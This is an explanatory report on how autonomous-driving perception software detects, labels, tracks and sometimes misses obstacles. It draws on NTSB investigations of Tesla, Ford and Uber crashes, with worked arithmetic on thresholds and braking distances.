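# How autonomous-driving perception misclassifies what is on the road, and how such failures are analysed

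## How does a driving system decide that the road ahead is clear?

Cars that steer and brake by themselves depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a description of the road and the objects on it. Much of this software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. A planner then uses this description to set the car's path and speed. Perception fails when the description leaves out something real, such as a truck standing across the lane, or is wrong about what it is or how it is moving.

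Many driving systems treat the road as clear when they detect no obstacle, without positively identifying open road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented one such design after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's initial motion plan was its mapped route, and the software changed that plan when the predicted path of a detected object crossed the vehicle's own. If the software detected no object, the vehicle kept to its initial plan, so it behaved the same way whether the road was empty or the software had missed a truck.

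### From one camera frame to a planned path

A camera records brightness and colour, which is enough to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the distance to each point they hit. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the frequency shift of the echo also gives the speed at which an object is approaching. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a statement from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, assigns lidar to three-dimensional shape, cameras to meaning, and radar to speed and to heavy rain, fog or dust. The Uber vehicle carried one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras.

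Commercial developers keep most of their settings private, but Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its own. These are a convenient guide, though a robotaxi company may well use quite different numbers. One of Autoware's detectors, BEVFusion, uses images from six cameras together with lidar points. The software first shrinks each image to about half its width and crops it, taking it from 1440 by 1080 pixels to 704 by 384. The network then returns 500 candidate objects, each with a box (position, size and heading), a label and a score between 0 and 1. The number of candidates is fixed, so even an empty road yields 500, nearly all with very low scores.

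The system discards candidate objects that score below a confidence threshold, then removes duplicates. A tracker links the remaining boxes to those of earlier frames. In CenterPoint, the design behind Autoware's default lidar detector, the network estimates each object's velocity, and the tracker matches the object to the closest one detected earlier (*Center-Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, 2021). Sensor fusion combines camera, radar and lidar evidence into one description. It can happen inside the network, as in BEVFusion, or later. The tracker in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* accepts up to twelve separate streams of detections. Prediction then extends each track into the future, by default along the lanes of a stored map, and the planner computes a motion that keeps clear of the predicted paths.

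In Autoware's *Perception* interface, the planner receives the object list, the lidar points that are not ground, and a grid map that marks cells hidden from the sensors as unknown, not as free. A truck missing from the object list can still appear in the points or the grid map. Occupancy prediction, in which a network estimates which space is filled, develops the same idea. Some networks also label every pixel of the image, with "road" as one of the labels. These systems do recognise road, but they can apply the label to the wrong thing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists among its threat scenarios a sticker that causes a network to interpret the vehicle carrying it as empty road.

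### Labelled examples and the background

The scores come from training. Annotators, often with the help of software, draw boxes around the objects in recorded frames and give each box a label from a fixed list. A training program runs the frames through the network, compares the output with the annotations, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, trained the BEVFusion model on about 35,000 lidar frames, going through them thirty times. At ten frames a second that would be roughly an hour of driving, although labelled frames usually come from many separate drives. Commercial developers have far more data. Waymo says its fleet covers millions of miles a week and that it feeds selected events back into training.

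BEVFusion has seven labels: car, truck, bus, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone and barrier. It has no label for an animal, although Autoware's message format for the planner allows one. If a cow stands in the road, the detector can either report it as one of these seven or not report it.

Background is whatever lies outside the annotated boxes. Some detectors have an explicit background label, and others represent background as a low score for every label on the list. Either way, training lowers the object scores wherever the annotators drew no box, so an object they overlooked or had no label for is put in the same category as asphalt and trees. The Uber software could label a detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", but the "other" label helps only after the software has detected an object.

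### A truck with a score of 0.35

Suppose a truck stands across the lane 80 metres ahead. The network returns a box with the right position and label but a score of 0.35. The software deletes the box because the score is below the threshold of 0.5, which leaves no detection of the truck for tracking or prediction to use. Every step after the network works as designed, but the planner receives a list that shows an empty lane, with no entry for a possible truck.

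The score may well rise as the car gets closer, but it can rise too late for the car to stop. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), braking at 7 metres per second squared, the Uber system's limit, takes about 45 metres. If the score passes 0.5 only when the truck is 40 metres away, the car hits it at around 8 metres per second even if it brakes at once.

Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint* page states that the value stored as an object's "existence probability" is the network's classification confidence, "not probability", so a score of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance that a truck is there. Networks often compute such scores with softmax, a formula that can give a high value to an input unlike anything in training. The page comes from an older edition of the documentation, in which the default threshold was 0.4. Version 2.0.0 uses 0.35 for the same type of detector. If our truck had the same score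 in both versions, it would be discarded under the old threshold and only just kept under the new one. Autoware's camera-only detector has a threshold of 0.2 and BEVFusion has one of 0.1, but scores from different networks are not on the same scale, so 0.1 is not necessarily the more cautious choice.

Why not set the threshold very low everywhere? Two measures describe the cost. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real:

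recall = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + missed objects)

precision = correct reports ÷ (correct reports + false reports)

The numbers below are invented, for a recording that contains 100 real vehicles.

| Threshold | Vehicles reported | Vehicles missed | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 24 | 96% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 201 | 99% | 33% |

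Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds six more vehicles but adds nineteen that do not exist. A false detection in the car's path can make it brake hard for no reason, which on a motorway endangers the traffic behind. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) describes the same trade-off, and *ByteTrackV2* (2023) calls the threshold a sensitive setting that needs careful tuning. Recall and precision do not account for where an object is. A missed car in a driveway counts as much as a missed truck in the lane, so a good average can hide misses in the car's path.

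A tracker can reduce the trade-off. *ByteTrack* (2021) first matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the tracks that remain. A truck that scored 0.8 a moment ago and scores 0.35 now, perhaps because something partly hides it, stays on the list. This doesn't help with a truck that has never scored above the threshold, because it has no existing track.

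### Five errors behind "it did not see the truck"

When a car drives into a crossing truck, as a Tesla did at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, "the car did not see it" could describe at least five different errors.

1. Not detected. The network produced no candidate at the truck's position, or only one with a negligible score.
2. Detected but discarded. There was a usable candidate, and a later step removed it. The confidence threshold is the obvious suspect but not the only one. Autoware also has filters that delete lidar points matching the stored map, drop objects that are not on a lane, and remove faint clusters likely to be raindrops.
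3. Wrongly labelled. The object is on the list under the wrong name. How much this matters depends on what the later steps do with the name. The Uber software assigned no direction of travel to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still.
4. Wrongly tracked or predicted. Box and label are right, but the estimated speed or the predicted path is wrong, for instance because the software expects a crossing truck to have left the lane in time.
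5. Correctly perceived but badly acted on. The description is accurate and the car still fails to brake, or brakes too late. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking.

Errors 1 and 2 both count as missed detections because the truck is absent from the output, but they call for different repairs. A network that produces no candidate probably needs new training data, while a discarded candidate may require only a different threshold. An investigator can tell the two errors apart only if the car recorded its candidates before the threshold removed them, or if someone can rerun the same software on the same sensor data. One crash can also involve several of the five errors.

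### Who is supposed to catch the error

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which this report calls driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human must watch the road and intervene when necessary. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its stated conditions, without relying on a human to step in. "Automated driving system" here means a Level 4 system or a prototype of one. The Uber vehicle was such a prototype. Uber designed it to do all the driving on its route and put an operator behind the wheel to supervise.

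A driving system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to operate. Uber's covered mapped routes in urban and rural areas, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but it was up to the operator to follow the weather rule.

The consequences of a missed detection depend on the level of automation. A Level 2 developer can set thresholds to avoid false braking and rely on the driver to notice a truck the system misses, which works as long as the driver is looking. A Level 4 developer has no driver to rely on. Waymo argues that Level 2 systems do not gradually improve into Level 4 ones, and calls that route a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, but the levels do differ in who catches the error.

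### When there is no object list to inspect

The description so far applies to modular software, in which perception, prediction and planning are separate stages, each passing a readable description to the next. Many developers have been moving from this to end-to-end designs, in which jointly trained networks map sensor data directly to the car's motion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing this approach.

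NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a well-documented example, takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and produces a short written rationale followed by a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. It does not have to produce a list of objects first, so there may be no box whose score an investigator could look up. The first four errors are then hard to tell apart, and may show up only as a path that runs through a truck. The rationale helps somewhat, but it is not a reliable record of what produced the path, because NVIDIA had to train the model specifically to make the two agree. It reports that this training improved agreement by 37%. NVIDIA also concedes that end-to-end systems remain fragile in rare, safety-critical situations, a problem it built the model to reduce.

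A network can produce a list of objects without using it to plan the car's path. Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024) outputs paths, objects and road layout from camera images, each in response to a separate prompt. Because the same network produces the path and the object list separately, the list could include a truck that the path does not avoid, or omit one that it does.

The commercial systems are more alike than their labels suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains the model in its fleet end to end. But Waymo told Axios that a *pure* end-to-end system could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. The design in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes learned signals between its parts but also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements.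 A separate onboard validation layer checks each proposed path. In its 2026 statement, Waymo says this layer is independent and tests paths against physical limits, traffic laws and the risk of collision.

How much this protects against a missed truck is less clear, because a collision check needs to know where the truck is. In the 2025 description, the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, and neither statement specifies whether the validation layer has its own perception. If it relies on the same list of objects, it will reject a bad path around a truck that the model detected but approve a path through a truck that the model missed.

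## Why have cars driven into stopped and crossing vehicles?

In at least five crashes between 2016 and 2024, a car with driver assistance switched on hit a vehicle that was stopped in its lane or crossing its path. Three Teslas crashed near Williston and in Delray Beach, Florida, and in Culver City, California. Two Fords crashed in San Antonio, Texas, and in Philadelphia. All had Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road.

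The sensors and software in these cars had trouble with a truck across the road, even though it is about as large as obstacles get, partly because designers had good reasons to distrust radar reports of stationary objects.

### Two trailers in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east near Williston at 74 mph, on a divided highway with a limit of 65. A truck coming the other way turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car.

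The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's automatic steering combined with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The car's log did not show that Autopilot had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, and the cruise control had registered no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds. The collision warning was on, as was automatic emergency braking, a separate function that applies the brakes when the software predicts an imminent collision, but neither activated. The driver did not brake either.

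The car driver had time to react. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had each other in view for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against.

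A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. There were no street lights near the junction, and it was four minutes before civil twilight, the part of dawn when people can manage outdoors without lamps. The driver had switched on Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Again, the car gave no warning, neither the car nor the driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver.

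The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that, according to Tesla, emergency braking would act only if the camera and the radar agreed on an object. Tesla said the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as it crossed, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. The NTSB does not present this account as its own finding. "Not consistently" suggests that the software found the truck in some frames and lost it in others, which would make this partly a missed detection and partly a tracking failure.

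Tesla also said that it had not designed its collision warning and emergency braking for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. In the owner's manual, it said Autopilot was meant for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The road at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, but the software let drivers turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

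The NTSB again said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed as contributing factors a design that let the driver disengage from driving and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted the federal regulator for having no way to check that manufacturers impose such restrictions.

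### Did the car mistake a white truck for the sky?

Tesla said in 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver in the Williston crash had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky, which describes a missed detection. People often say the car mistook a white truck for the sky. This implies that the software detected the trailer but mislabelled it, and nothing that investigators recovered shows that it did.

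Investigators could not confirm Tesla's version either, because the camera images recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event and did not show how the trailer had appeared on camera. The NTSB did establish that the log contained no detection of the truck and that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

The lighting evidence is mixed. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem, which fits with the sun being behind the car. But a sunlit white trailer can have little contrast with a bright sky, and this may well have contributed to the camera's failure to detect it. Poor contrast cannot explain the radar's failure, because colour makes no difference to radar. At Delray Beach, the car hit the trailer even though there was no bright sky and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge and amber marker lights, which worked when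 investigators inspected it.

Track tests also suggest that emergency braking systems of the time handled crossing vehicles badly in general, not just a white trailer against the sky. After the Williston crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a defect inquiry. According to the NTSB, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. The Tesla did avoid a collision in most of the rear-end tests. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that it had designed its emergency braking, up to model year 2016, to brake for crossing vehicles.

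### A fire truck and two stopped cars

A Tesla also ran into the back of a stationary fire truck in Culver City on 22 January 2018. Unlike crossing traffic, a stopped vehicle in the car's own lane is the kind of obstacle that designers intend emergency braking to handle. The NTSB drew on this crash and the two in Florida in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on a Tesla that hit a highway crash barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB has since cited the Culver City crash as an example of drivers relying too much on automation and ceasing to monitor it.

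Much more is public about the two Fords because the NTSB published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera checks where they are looking. Each car sensed the road ahead with one camera, a mid-range radar and two short-range radars at the front corners.

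At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver died. It was dark, but street lights lit the road. The Honda had been in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Its hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived, and a stretched bulb filament indicated that a brake or parking light had been on at the moment of impact. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The Ford's log shows that emergency braking was enabled but that the software never requested it. The module that should have stored the sensors' output recorded nothing.

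The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, because of distraction (likely by the navigation screen) and overreliance on the automation. It said the inability of Ford's system, including its emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position. The Honda's driver had a very high blood alcohol level and may have stopped there because of it.

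Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was doing 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and both men died. The spot lay between two street lights, with little direct light. This time the module did save its data, five times a second for the last two seconds:

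| Time before impact | Combined camera and radar result |
|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right |
| 1.6 s to 0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| Impact | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0; software requests a collision warning |

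The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. After it left the lane, the log shows no vehicle ahead for about a second, while the Ford closed from roughly 50 metres to 20. The log then shows the Elantra at 15 metres with a confidence of 0, when emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The NTSB could not determine whether the warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late to help.

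The camera was working. A still image from one second before impact shows the back of a car about 30 metres away, with what looks like a person standing next to it, and the variables that monitor the camera for blockage were normal. But the camera software never reported a threat. The NTSB therefore thinks that the late detection most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger braking.

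Investigators found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either Ford. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that in conditions like these (high speed, a stationary vehicle, darkness and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby), they would not expect current systems that combine radar and camera to reach the confidence needed to brake.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. It listed her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run that far above the speed limit as contributing factors, but not the failure to detect the Elantra.

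### Why radar reports of stopped vehicles are easy to discount

Radar is good at measuring how fast something is approaching. When a car travelling at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) follows a vehicle doing 25 metres per second, the radar measures an approach speed of 6 metres per second, which nothing fixed to the ground would produce. A stopped truck approaches at 31 metres per second, as do road signs and bridges, so the radar can tell the truck from them only by its position.

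This is difficult at long range. A radar beam 2 degrees wide has spread by 150 metres to

2 × 150 × tan(1°) ≈ 5 metres,

which is wider than a motorway lane (about 3.7 metres). An echo from within the beam could come from a truck in the lane or from a sign beside it. The same applies vertically, where a coarse radar may be unable to tell whether an object is on the road or hanging above it. The beam narrows to about 2.4 metres at a distance of 70 metres, and the question becomes easier to answer. But braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

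31² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 70 metres

to stop. It covers the 80 metres in between in about 2.6 seconds, so the software has roughly that long to make up its mind if the car is to stop in time.

A crossing truck causes the same problem even though it is moving, because radar measures only the part of an object's speed that points towards or away from the sensor. The truck at Delray Beach was moving at 11 mph, almost all of it sideways, so as it crossed directly ahead, radar would have measured nearly the same closing speed for it as for a signpost.

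Cars are not made to brake for every stationary echo because even a low error rate would make them brake repeatedly for nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes twenty fixed objects per mile and its software mistakes one in ten thousand of them for a stopped vehicle in the lane. The car would then brake needlessly once every 500 miles on average.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's Mach-E does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even when it has detected one. The system treats a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the limit applies to a car that broke down before the Ford arrived but not to one that brakes to a halt in front of it. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because signs, overpasses and bridge supports cause false alarms, and because sudden false braking affects the traffic behind.

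Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so even a confident detection would not have made the cruise control slow the car. Emergency braking was the only automatic protection left. The rule addresses a legitimate concern about false braking, but it removes a layer of protection at the speeds where a collision does the most harm. The owner's manual did not mention the rule, so a driver who had seen the car slow for stopped traffic in town had no obvious way of knowing that it would not do so on the motorway.

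### What the camera has to add

If the radar cannot distinguish a truck from a bridge, the camera has to. The camera also has weaknesses, and two of them seem to have been involved in these crashes.

Darkness is one factor. Ford warns in its manual that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. In Philadelphia, the Elantra's centre brake light was off, and the NTSB could not tell from the images whether its other rear lights were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights. But the Honda in San Antonio stood on a lit road and probably had lights on, so missing lights do not explain every crash.

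The other is the side view. In traffic, a car's cameras mostly capture the backs of other vehicles, so a network trained on ordinary driving has probably seen far fewer trailers from the side. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a target. The side of a trailer is a long, plain surface, and at Delray Beach its lower edge was 1.1 metres above the ground, so part of the road beyond would have been visible underneath. One common way to estimate distance from a single camera is to find where an object touches the road, but when a trailer spans the whole lane, its wheels may be well off to the side. This is a plausible reason for the unsteady tracking that Tesla described, but the NTSB's report contains no network output to confirm it.

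Requiring the camera and the radar to agree protects against false braking, since a shadow produces no radar echo and the camera can recognise a bridge. But the car then misses any obstacle that either sensor misses. In these crashes, the radar may have detected the obstacle for some time, but this was not enough to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera.

### How much could emergency braking have done?

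When Ford built the two Mach-Es, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also tested braking at up to 25 mph, and the European programme, Euro NCAP, tested at up to about 50 mph. The NTSB notes that the Mach-E performed well in all of these tests.

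At 25 mph, however, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops within 9 metres. The software can therefore start braking when the obstacle is close, where the radar beam is narrow and the object fills much of the camera image. At 70 mph it must start braking nearly eight times as far away. A good result at 25 mph is therefore weak evidence that a system will work at motorway speeds, and the NTSB considered the failure to respond in these two crashes "not unexpected". A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 does cover motorway speeds.

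The timing of detection matters more than whether the system detects the obstacle. In Philadelphia, the log first showed the Elantra 0.4 seconds before the impact. Had the Ford braked fully from that instant, it would have lost only about 6 mph, and the crash would have been almost as violent. Braking slightly earlier would have made it much less severe. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (about 45 metres) away at 1 g, which is harder than the 7 metres per second squared used above. According to crash data that the NTSB cites, the probability of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The car in this example starts braking about 1.3 seconds before it would otherwise have hit. At that point in Philadelphia, the log still showed no vehicle ahead.

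By a rough estimate, a system that recognised the truck almost at once could have barely avoided the Delray Beach crash. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, around 13 metres back from the front of the truck. If the truck held a steady 11 mph, its front had crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 68 metres to stop. A driver watching the truck approach the road could have started slowing sooner.

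At 45 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia would have needed about 29 metres to stop instead of 74. It would also have been below the 65 mph cut-off, so the cruise control could have responded to a stopped car. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

### Inattention and perception limits as joint causes

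Manufacturers argue from the definition of Level 2 that the driver is responsible for these crashes, and that they never promised the system would detect everything. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry, which covered 43,781 Teslas, in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed.

That finding is compatible with perception having been a cause, in the ordinary sense of something without which the crash would probably not have happened. In San Antonio, an attentive driver would probably have avoided the Honda, as a Chevrolet driver had moments earlier by changing lanes. A system that detected the Honda in time would probably also have avoided it, or at least hit it much more slowly, so both the driver and the system had to fail. The case against the driver is a little weaker in Philadelphia, where the stopped cars were in view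 for at most about five seconds at the Ford's speed and the Genesis may have blocked part of that view. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars, but she lost control and hit the barriers.

A system that steers can be at fault for missing a truck even if nobody designed it to detect one, because it affects whether the driver is watching. Nobody blames ordinary cruise control for failing to detect a truck, because it does not steer and its driver has to keep looking at the road. When a car steers itself and nearly always gets it right, drivers stop checking. The NTSB has repeatedly found that people are poor at monitoring automation. Drivers become less attentive as the system performs better, so it would be wrong to multiply a small chance of a missed truck by a small chance of an inattentive driver as if the two were independent.

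NHTSA later moved closer to this view. In April 2024 it closed a much larger Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on drivers. The agency concluded that Autopilot monitored driver engagement too weakly for a system that drivers could use so freely.

Checking whether a driver is paying attention is also a perception problem. At 69 mph, the Tesla at Delray Beach would have waited about 25 seconds before first reminding the driver to hold the wheel, but the driver had less than ten seconds before the crash. Ford's camera-based system gave a warning after the driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight. The NTSB found that Ford's software rated the driver as attentive during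 the last five seconds before each Ford crash, with high confidence in the Philadelphia crash.

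## How can a detected object still be hit?

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away. That was almost four times the distance it needed to stop at its speed. The software continued to detect her until the impact, but it repeatedly changed her classification, and each time it stopped using its earlier record of her movement.

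### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m., on a dry road with street lighting, the woman was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes from the car's left to its right, away from any crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph, just under the limit. The main entries from the NTSB's timeline are below. The radar detected her first, and the lidar supplied the labels after that.

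| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
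| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car's slight loss of speed had nothing to do with her. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

The software never predicted that she would cross the road, although she was crossing it for the whole 5.6 seconds. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had recently been detected, with a goal that depended on the object's label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. When her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, treated her as a new object with no known speed, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

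When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software again had a little movement history to use. But a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves less than half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds. The goal seems to have outweighed this movement, because the prediction changed from standing still to travelling along the left lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path.

The software treated every object labelled "other" as stationary and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the path and labelled "other", and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan suited a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the plan no longer worked.

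Uber's software never labelled the woman pushing the bicycle as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, since Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the missing crosswalk explains the failure to predict her path better than it explains the wrong label, because, as the NTSB describes the design, crosswalks affected the goal the software assigned to a pedestrian after labelling. The outline of a person behind a bicycle may have contributed as much to the wrong label. A steady pedestrian label could have helped even without a crosswalk, because the software could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it had continuously labelled as a pedestrian.

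### How much braking was still possible?

At 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs

19.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop. At first detection it had about 5.6 × 19.8 ≈ 110 metres. At 1.2 seconds it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 23 metres left, when it needed nearly 27. Full braking from that moment would still have cut the impact speed to about 16 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph.

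This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, that the car otherwise holds its speed, and that the pedestrian's position is a fixed point. The first assumption matters most, because Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It covers about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before it stops, a total of about 41 metres instead of the calculated 28.

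With the jerk limit included, the last chance to stop came a little over 2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the car was nearly 50 metres away and could still have stopped within Uber's limits, but the software was predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

A third rule, the one-second delay on braking, applied when the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required more braking or jerk than its limits allowed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the car could then avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they permitted. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design therefore ruled out hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision that had become unavoidable.

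In the Tempe crash, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert then sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian.

By the same rough arithmetic, removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, even though it looks like the most damaging of the three rules. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at 5 metres per second cubed, the car would have hit her at about 34 mph. At 20 metres per second cubed, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost before the delay began, while the software was predicting that she would stay out of the lane.

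### Ordinary rules and an unstable label

Each rule had at least a plausible reason. An object's past positions could mislead if a new label means that the sensors have picked up a different object. Most unidentified things near a road, such as bins and bushes, stand still. The delay was meant to guard against false alarms. The software followed these rules as designed and reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

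The rules became dangerous because the label kept changing. Even a wrong label would have let the history build up if it had stayed the same, and the changes would have mattered much less if the software had kept the history. Losing an object briefly can have a similar effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a highway simulation in which the vehicle ahead was made to vanish for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and the following vehicle crashed in 27% of runs.

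The Tempe crash involved three of the five errors behind "it did not see the truck": a wrong label, a wrong prediction, and a failure to brake once the software had detected the danger. The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

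The other safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or soften the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

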